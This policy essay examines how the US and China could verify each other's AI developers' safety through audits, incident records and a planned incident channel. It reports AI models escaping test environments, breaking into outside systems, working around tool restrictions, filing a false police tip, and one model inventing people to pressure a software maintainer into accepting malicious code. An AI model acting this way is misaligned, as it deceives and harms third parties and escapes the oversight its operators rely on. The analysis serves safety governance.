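Developers usually choose their outside evaluators, and some pay them. The Index's reviewers criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for this. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

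These safeguards reduce commercial bias but not national bias. Chinese officials may suspect an American auditor of protecting OpenAI because it is an American company, even if the auditor has no financial ties to it.

Raters and auditors also belong to a small community. Staff from SaferAI and METR helped write Brundage's auditing proposal, as did Robert Trager, one of the Index's seven reviewers. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement against Anthropic, supplies some of the test scores that the Index uses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* mentions that the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. This is unsurprising in a young field with few experts. But nobody who wrote the auditing proposal lists a Chinese institution as an employer, and Chinese officials could reasonably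 see the standards, the scores and the auditors as products of a single Western circle.

One of the Index's seven volunteer reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in China, where he is a professor at Renmin University and the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Future of Life Institute hopes the reviewers' grades will pressure companies to improve, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether Zeng and the American reviewers agreed about DeepSeek or OpenAI. If they did, publishing their grades would make the Index more believable to the Chinese and American governments, though reviewers might then feel pressure to defend their own country's companies.

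A favourable verdict is more convincing when it comes from someone with a motive to find fault. Suppose the Chinese government is 50% confident that an American developer is competent. If a lenient American auditor passes 95% of competent developers and 60% of incompetent ones, a pass should raise that confidence to 61%. If a hostile Chinese auditor passes only 60% of competent developers and 10% of incompetent ones, a pass should raise it to 86%. A failure is more convincing when it comes from the American auditor, and should lower the Chinese government's confidence to 11%, compared with 31% for a failure from the Chinese auditor.

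The two governments could get some of both benefits by appointing auditors jointly. The United States and Iran did something similar in 1981, when they set up a tribunal to settle financial claims after the hostage crisis. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose three more from other countries. In 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish one, but the tribunal went on to settle nearly all of the several thousand private claims. An AI audit panel could be appointed the same way and publish its dissents. A finding that members from both countries supported would then carry more weight than one that split them by nationality.

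Experts from China and the West already write together about AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has contributors from American and British institutions, as well as a researcher from Concordia AI in Beijing. But the report reviews the science and doesn't grade companies, so no contributor had to pass or fail a developer from their own country.

Another approach would have each country audit its own developers and let the other country inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American body that inspects the accountants of companies listed in the United States. China refused to let the Board inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban companies from American stock exchanges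 if the Board could not inspect their accountants. China allowed inspections in 2022, and the Board found faults in most of the audits it checked in the first round.

China agreed because it feared losing access to an American market, much as Mexico did when it reformed its aviation authority. The United States has less leverage over a Chinese AI developer that raises its money at home and gives its models away, and China has little over OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their services there.

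## Does sharing accidents and near misses reassure or alarm?

An auditor might spend a few months inside a company, but things go wrong there all year round. A foreign government could therefore ask a developer for a running record of its accidents and near misses. Most readers would take a long record as a bad sign. It may be a good one, because the number of reports also depends on how hard the developer looks for trouble and how much of it the developer admits:

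reports = events × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose Developer A has 100 near misses in a year, detects 80 of them and publishes reports on 72. Developer B has 300, detects 60 and publishes reports on 18. An official who only counts reports will think A is four times as dangerous as B, though A had a third as many near misses. A failed to detect 20 near misses and B failed to detect 240, and any of those could happen again because nobody has fixed the cause.

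Trends can mislead in the same way. If B cuts its near misses to 200 the next year and raises its detection rate to 60%, while still disclosing 30% of those it detects, its reports double to 36.

An official who knew what share of events a developer detects, and what share of those it discloses, could work back from the number reported to the total. Outsiders can't see what a developer chose to withhold, but a developer can estimate how much it fails to detect. It could stage harmless imitation escapes and count how many its monitors catch. It could also search the same logs twice by different methods. Suppose the first search finds 60 events and the second finds 50, with 40 in common. The second search found two-thirds of the events in the first, so if the two searches are independent, it probably found about two-thirds of all events, which would put the total at about 75. Biologists estimate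 fish populations the same way.

Anthropic came close to running such a check in 2026. In July it disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models had got into outside companies' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

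The second search is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that catches only half of such events would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the people who designed this search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

### How aviation and nuclear power share bad news

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the other airlines didn't hear about it.

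The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names of people and airlines before publishing the reports. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. China runs a similar system. The reports show what goes wrong in a cockpit and how crews recover, which makes them excellent for preventing accidents. They are nearly useless for judging a rival's competence, because readers can't tell which airline is careless or, since reporting is voluntary, how common a mistake is.

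Nuclear regulators publicly rate individual events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both 7. A foreign minister can understand such a number at once. But each country rates its own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima a 4 and raised it to 7 a month later. The IAEA also warns against using the scale to compare countries' safety. A level-1 event gets the same rating whether it went no further because the staff were alert or because they were lucky.

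Chernobyl's reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced it two days later, after contamination on a worker's shoes had set off an alarm at a Swedish power station. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may send dangerous radioactivity across a border, the country responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. The convention doesn't require countries to report near misses or accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report weapons accidents.

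The country that has an accident decides whether to give notice of it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex. Russia denied any accident, and no country gave notice of one.

A government that hides a nuclear release has to expect foreign instruments to detect it, but an AI developer that hides an incident has less reason to expect outsiders to find out. Two of the companies that Claude models broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. For now, foreign governments mostly depend on developers to report their own incidents.

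### Three incidents in 2026

Three incidents from 2026 are useful tests of safety culture because the organisations published enough dates to show how quickly they noticed each problem and how soon they admitted it.

| Incident | Earliest dated event | Detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government test of several models | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Claude's actions on real websites | May | Late September | 9 October |
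| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | 25 September |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of seven models in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of them took action against real people and organisations instead. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

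AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alarm, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. The alarm came from the institute's general security monitoring, because it had no live monitoring of the tests themselves. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. It conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk of open access quickly enough as models improved.

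The disclosure was unusually complete. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing, and contacted others who were affected. It also gave the number of runs, so readers can calculate rates. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The count depends on the unit, because the same events make up one incident, 10 runs or 19 separate actions.

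To correct the problems, AISI announced tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, checks that each task is solvable and an audit of past tests. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) published a further investigation the same day, so the tester and the developer examined the model's behaviour separately.

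Reactions to the disclosure were mixed. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. In Australia, Shepparton News took the report as a sign of lax safeguards around testing. A foreign official should give more weight to the embarrassing parts, such as the missing monitoring, because a publicity stunt would be unlikely to include them. But the missing monitoring was AISI's, so the case is better evidence about the institute's safety culture than about Anthropic's.

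Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted forms it should not have, reached restricted data and evaded limits on one of its tools. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that another model filed 20 visa applications with the State Department, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them.

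Anthropic found these incidents only in late September. The Philadelphia police first heard about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic had monitored its models poorly, which counts against its competence, but it also reported a tip that the police had not noticed and might never have traced, which is evidence of its honesty.

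Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that the company had already built in response to the summer's incidents. The monitor blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and began changing how it trains Claude. It left out the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Abroad, Singapore's Business Times ran the news under a headline about "new AI misbehaviour", which suggested a pattern. The strongest reaction came from the White House, which said that day that companies had to report such incidents.

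**OpenAI's September pause.** A research model that was supposed to train without live internet access reached a public chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet, but was right that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

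OpenAI permanently ended that training run, added controls at two points, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the pause lasted until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had failed. If so, the quick alarm was less useful than it seemed. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

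Journalists in both countries stressed that similar incidents had happened before. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, from the Californian broadcaster KQED, noted that this was the second pause in three months. The Beijing newspaper, citing Chinese state television, described a series of loss-of-control accidents, but the same article also gave the 15-minute and three-minute figures and OpenAI's view that this incident was less serious than earlier ones. A Chinese official could have used the article to argue either that OpenAI keeps losing control of its models or that it notices quickly when it does.

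OpenAI did best on speed, but only in the one incident it was handling. Suppose a competent developer notices 80% of escapes within an hour and an incompetent one notices 20%. One fast catch should then raise a rival government's confidence that the developer is competent from 50% to 80%, provided the developer would also have published a slow catch.

### Duties to report an incident

A government can't warn another about an incident that its own companies have not reported to it. On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not explain how it would punish companies that failed to disclose. It also did not define "incidents", so a cautious company might report hundreds of trivial events while another reports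 only disasters.

Other rules are more exact. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the false murder tip would not count. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice have two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 set much shorter deadlines. Network operators have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. But these rules were written for hacked or broken networks, and it is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report a model that escaped and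 damaged nothing.

### The planned US-China incident channel

The incident channel Washington and Beijing announced in September is the only agreed part of their wider dialogue that deals directly with accidents. Five days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He later described a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements still did not explain which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

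The incidents of 2026 show how much depends on what triggers a warning. Mythos 5 is an American model, but it misbehaved on a British government computer, so Washington might have had to warn Beijing about an event in London. OpenAI's model briefly reached the internet and hurt nobody, and governments might disagree about whether that was serious. EconoTimes also reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Australia had a direct interest in that incident but has no place in the channel.

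Who staffs the channel matters because the official who receives a warning has to judge whether a technical explanation makes sense. Neither government has named a contact point, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan also lacked any role for private companies. OpenAI's reviewers knew about the September escape within about 18 minutes, but a warning could not go through the channel until the company told Washington.

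The governments haven't published a deadline for a warning. They also haven't said whether the receiver may ask questions, whether the sender must give a fuller account later, or whether the receiver should hold off retaliating while engineers establish the facts. EconoTimes cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

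Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires only that both countries admit they are vulnerable, not that they have strategic trust. He would begin with named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. That seems the right way to start a channel, but the two governments may still not use it. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

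### Emergency warnings and records of past events

Even a channel that works perfectly will give a foreign government little evidence about a developer's competence. An emergency warning and a record of past events serve different purposes:

| | Emergency warning | Record of past events |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within minutes or hours | At regular intervals, after an investigation |
| Contents | One serious event, with many facts uncertain | Every event above a low threshold, including near misses |
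| Readers | Officials on duty | Engineers and analysts |
| Purpose | Prevent a misreading and help others defend themselves | Show how well a developer detects and corrects faults |
| Likely failure | Silence or a false alarm | Leaving out the worst cases |

If the channel carries only emergencies, every message will be bad news, and neither side will have seen enough routine reports from the other to judge whether to trust it. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this with their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988 and mostly carried routine treaty notices, so staff on both sides used the link constantly and would have noticed if it broke. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking. Regular exchanges about small incidents could build that habit, and a government that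 had found fifty such reports accurate would have some reason to believe an urgent one.

Few countries have the institutions to share accidents and near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. Only 6 had stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing, and 7 had them for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises. Sixteen had stable arrangements for monitoring risks, which means many countries monitor risks without a settled way to pass on what they find.

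These figures come from public information up to the end of August, so a country with a good but secret system would score badly. The report also warns against reading them as a ranking. Academics from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge jointly led the work, with contributors including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Western organisations. The report recommends building on a common reporting format from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that China has not joined. The Chinese companies' contribution to this recommendation suggests that Beijing might accept a format it did not write.

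The report shows how hard it will be to agree on definitions. It defines an AI incident as an event that leads to consequences such as injury, damage to infrastructure or loss of property. OpenAI's September escape probably doesn't meet that definition. A shared record would need a separate category for near misses, or it would leave out most of the evidence about how developers catch problems early.

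### What a shared record should contain

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers keep records of all safety incidents, including who was involved, the causes and the response. It notes that existing public databases mostly record harm from released products and leave out near misses. Under the plan, governments, other developers and independent experts would receive the information on risks, but only governments would see the commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models.

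A record meant to reassure a rival needs a few more fields, so that readers can judge the share of events a developer detects:

| Field | What a foreign reader can learn |
|---|---|
| When the event began, and when staff noticed it, contained it and told those affected | How quickly the developer responds |
| How staff found it, for example through live monitoring, a search of old logs or an outsider's complaint | Whether they would find the next one |
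| Which model was involved, in what setting, and which safeguards were on | Whether the same thing could happen in ordinary use |
| The actual harm and the worst plausible harm | How serious the near miss was |
| How many similar runs the developer carried out | How often this happens |
| How much of its logs the developer searched | How many events it may have missed |
| The cause, and how sure investigators are | Whether they understand the failure |
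| The correction, and the result of a test of it | Whether the repair works |
| Earlier events of the same kind | Whether previous repairs lasted |

None of these fields shows what a developer left out. The two governments could ask developers to number incidents consecutively, as soon as staff open a file on each one, and to list every number in the record even where the details stay secret. Missing numbers would show how many cases the developer withheld. A dishonest company could avoid opening a file, but its staff would have to go along with that.

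The rules should also stop developers from dismissing an event because the model thought it was in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the British test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers still treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

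Kolt and colleagues suggest that only developers who contribute reports should receive them. That rule would suit two rival governments, but they should apply it to the fields in each report rather than the number of reports. If the totals had to match, Developer A would have to hold back 54 of its 72 reports because Developer B had only 18.

### Blame, liability and exploitation

The White House warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate correction, and called Anthropic's use of government systems fraudulent. Firm language may speed up reports of serious incidents, but it could discourage companies from searching old logs for minor ones, since Anthropic's search got it into trouble. Fear of blame also helped keep laboratory accidents secret. Aviation's approach would work fairly well for AI. Regulators could waive penalties for unintentional incidents that a company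 reports promptly, and still penalize concealment. Promises between rival governments are harder to enforce. Beijing and Washington could promise not to use shared reports in trade disputes or propaganda, but if one broke that promise, the other could punish it only by ending the exchange.

Companies also worry that an honest report will become evidence against them in court. In the United States, people who sue over an air crash cannot use the federal investigators' official report as evidence, though they can still use the underlying facts. Lawmakers could protect shared AI reports in the same way, and victims could still sue, but without the convenience of citing the report.

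Exploitation is the most serious of these risks when a report reveals how a model got out or which system it got into. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. AI developers could similarly share the dates, severity and general cause at once, and the technical details after the repair. Until then, foreign readers would have to rely on the developer's word, as readers of Anthropic's October report still do.

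Some causes of incidents are safer to share. Anthropic attributed most of its October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in other companies' models. A Chinese developer that learned about this tendency could check its own models for it without learning how to break into anything.

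## Who could deliver the evidence, and what must stay secret?

Private companies own the incident records, test results and monitoring logs that a rival government would want to see, but the rival will usually question the companies' own government. Officials can honestly vouch only for what they have seen, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has published rules that let it routinely see how developers detect and contain a misbehaving model.

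### What Washington can obtain

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that invites developers to show the government powerful models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, add that a company faces no penalty for staying out, though it may find government contracts harder to win.

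This process would give Washington little to show Beijing. The tests measure how well a model can hack, so officials learn how dangerous it is but not whether the company could contain it. The testing process is also classified. An endorsement from the NSA would probably persuade few people in China. *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (Wang, 2026), an article in a Chinese military newspaper, described the order as a way to build an "AI military-industrial complex".

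The detailed rules are secret too. The White House finished them by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and briefed the large developers the next day, according to Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They were still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether they stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign official refused access by an American company therefore can't tell whether the company is hiding something or obeying Washington.

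The American government has more power in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release it broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this as licensing without a law. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but these events support that description. Still, the government was using its power to control who could use a model, and delaying a release doesn't show officials how a company monitors its models.

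The voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September comes closer to safety competence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are supposed to cover a model's alignment as well as its abilities. The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

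Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list involves one company inspecting another. The auditors' reports could be excellent evidence, but Washington would still have to persuade the companies to hand them over.

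Congress could give the government's powers a firmer legal basis. The Center for American Progress argues that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure and court review. It describes two recent bills that have not become law, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

### What Beijing can obtain

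The Chinese government has clearer legal powers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China and complete a security assessment. Regulators can inspect the service, and the company must then explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

Under technical guidance from 2024, the company being assessed builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them. The model must answer at least 90% of those acceptably and refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. The questions mostly concern what the model says, such as whether its answers undermine the state, discriminate or infringe somebody's rights, so a model could get a perfect score and still break out of a test environment.

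The 2023 rules also don't apply to a model that a company keeps in-house. Beijing could demand to see such a model, and few Chinese companies would refuse. But an American official can't know whether Beijing has done so, or whether the people who examined the model knew what to look for.

### Five possible carriers

Evidence could also reach a rival without going through a government.

| Carrier | What it can see | Whom it answers to | Why a rival might believe it | Why a rival might discount it |
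|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | What it can demand from companies or learn by spying | Political leaders | A lie could cost it later agreements | It wants its own companies to win |
| AI safety institute | Models, sometimes before release | Usually a ministry | Its engineers can explain their methods to other engineers | The same ministry may promote national industry |
| Developer | Everything, if it looks | Owners, customers and courts | It knows the most, and lying may be illegal | It chooses what to show |
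| Scientists meeting unofficially | Published research and what colleagues tell them | Employers and funders | They can admit weaknesses without committing a state | They rarely see company records and can't promise anything |
| Third country or international body | What both sides let it see | Its own government or members | It may have no frontier developer to protect | It may depend on one side |

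Governments have held few talks about AI, and these have produced little evidence. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a government can make that promise without asking developers for anything. China's commerce ministry called the September 2026 talks the first, despite the Geneva meeting.

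A government may also send mixed messages. In the same week that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of incidents, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, has given China a reason to be careful in such talks. She recommended dialogue as a way to understand Chinese vulnerabilities in AI, "much less how to exploit it". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported her remarks in a Hong Kong newspaper, where Chinese officials could easily have read them. Chu was trying to persuade Americans that talking to China is worthwhile, but a Chinese developer that admitted a weakness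 would risk having Americans exploit it.

AI safety institutes are better at technical work, and Britain's institute has shown it will publish its own mistakes. But a Chinese official would notice that the American institute, CAISI, belongs to the department that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies launched in 2025. Foreign institutes could talk to it, but it has no known legal power to make a company hand over its records.

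Developers can speak to foreign governments directly, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI did at the UN Security Council in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg points out that only a few rich companies could easily meet the safety standards the two men had in mind, and Pakistan's representative warned against using safety as an excuse to deny countries technology. Listeners could therefore suspect a commercial motive even when the evidence is sound.

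Unofficial scientific meetings have produced more agreement. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, leading Western and Chinese scientists signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They signed as individuals, so no company had to prove it followed this rule.

Scientists can do more if they are allowed to take measurements. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The Soviet Union had paused its tests, so at first there were no Soviet explosions to detect. But the project showed that Americans could work near a secret site without learning its secrets, two years before the two governments ran their own joint experiment. Similarly, an AI developer might let foreign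 researchers measure how quickly its monitors detect a harmless simulated escape by an AI model.

Third countries and international bodies have mostly hosted meetings. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions met in Singapore in 2025 and agreed on priorities for safety research. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 UN members took part in a dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026, informed by a report from the UN's scientific panel. Neither meeting examined a developer. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that month with 29 countries, but none of them is a major Western democracy, so American officials would probably have little trust in it.

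None of these parties has both full access and the trust of both sides, so they would have to work together. The developer could supply the records, its national safety institute could check them, and an examiner from a third country could answer the questions that a rival government wouldn't trust the other two to answer.

### Sorting the evidence by sensitivity

How far each kind of evidence can travel depends on what a hostile reader could do with it.

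| Evidence | What a rival could gain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Better tests for its own models, and some chance to prepare for the sender's | Everyone, if testers keep the final questions secret |
| Results | An estimate of what the model can do | Everyone, for behaviour such as lying; governments, for dangerous abilities |
| Dangerous prompts | A working way to misuse the model | The developer and its own safety institute until the developer has fixed the problem |
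| Security arrangements | A guide for thieves, or for a model trying to avoid its monitors | An examiner at the developer's site |
| Model internals | A copy of the model, or help in building one | An examiner using the developer's machines |
| Unreleased capabilities | Early warning of a military or commercial advantage | The developer's own government; a rival learns only whether the model has crossed an agreed threshold |

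Some of this evidence becomes less sensitive with time. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is fairly harmless once the developer has fixed every copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that others have downloaded, so a Chinese company that releases its weights may have good reason to keep such prompts secret for longer than an American company that doesn't.

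Even a statement that a model has crossed a threshold reveals some information. OpenAI accepted this when it announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. A rival could learn from the announcement that such a model was possible, but not how to build it.

### Legal barriers and possible remedies

**Export control** has become the most unpredictable barrier for American companies. The June letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its Mythos and Fable models, even one of its own employees in the United States. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But applying this rule to people who only send a model questions over the internet was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends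 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside its control. A bill the House of Representatives passed in January would extend the department's authority to remote access.

The letter applied to all countries, so Swiss and Singaporean examiners would have needed a licence just as Chinese ones would. The department sent it without consulting other agencies, according to testimony reported by S&P Global. The government lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. But a company planning a foreign test can't be sure it won't receive a similar letter the day before.

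The department could clear a named foreign examiner for a stated set of tests. It did something similar in the same dispute on 26 June, when it let named organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Companies can also publish their test methods, because American export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain.

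**Classification** is easiest to avoid at the start, by running a separate, unclassified set of tests for foreign readers. If a developer's only test results come from the NSA's process, officials would have to declassify them before showing them to China. Where the evidence is already secret, intelligence agencies sometimes write a report in two parts, the second of which omits sources and methods so that they can give it to outsiders, though a rival would have to trust that the omissions didn't change the meaning.

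The Chemical Weapons Convention has well-developed rules for protecting **trade secrets** during inspections. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. It must then try to find another way to satisfy their concerns about anything it has hidden. An AI developer could similarly hide its training methods while an examiner watches a shutdown drill. Chinese companies would also need Beijing to approve each kind of record beforehand, because Chinese law restricts sending important data abroad and handing data to foreign law enforcement.

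**Competition law** matters when companies exchange evidence with each other. If several developers share their release dates and agree to delay, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict supply. Congress addressed a similar fear in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they shared technical signs of hacking. The act also preserved the legal protection of trade secrets they shared with the government. A law for AI incidents could copy these terms, but it should not protect the sharing of prices or sales plans, which nobody needs to judge safety.

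**Liability** is already a concern for developers. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic has warned investors of unpredictable legal claims. A company's lawyers will therefore want to approve every sentence sent to a foreign government. Giving these disclosures the protection that air crash reports have in American courts would help. The company can also keep the factual record separate from its lawyers' advice, because showing that advice to a foreign government could let the people suing obtain it.

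### A disclosure package for one incident

In the invented case of the model that found a route to the internet, suppose the model is unreleased and escaped for three hours through a flaw in software that many other companies use. The developer wants to show, without naming the model or revealing the flaw, that it contained the incident. It could divide the evidence among four recipients.

| Recipient | What it receives | What the developer withholds |
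|---|---|---|
| The public, within 15 days | When the escape began and ended, how staff noticed it, the known harm, the general type of cause, and a digital fingerprint of the full incident file | The model's name and abilities, the flaw, and details of the monitoring |
| Its own government, within 24 hours | The model's name, the flaw, the logs, and a list of outside systems the model reached | The model's weights and training methods |
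| The rival government, at once if the model may have reached its networks, otherwise with the public | The public facts to the minute, the internet addresses the model used, a named contact, and later the examiner's answers | The model's name, the flaw, and the complete logs |
| A neutral examiner, within a month | The full file, supervised use of the model at the developer's site, and interviews with staff | Training methods; the examiner also can't take copies away |

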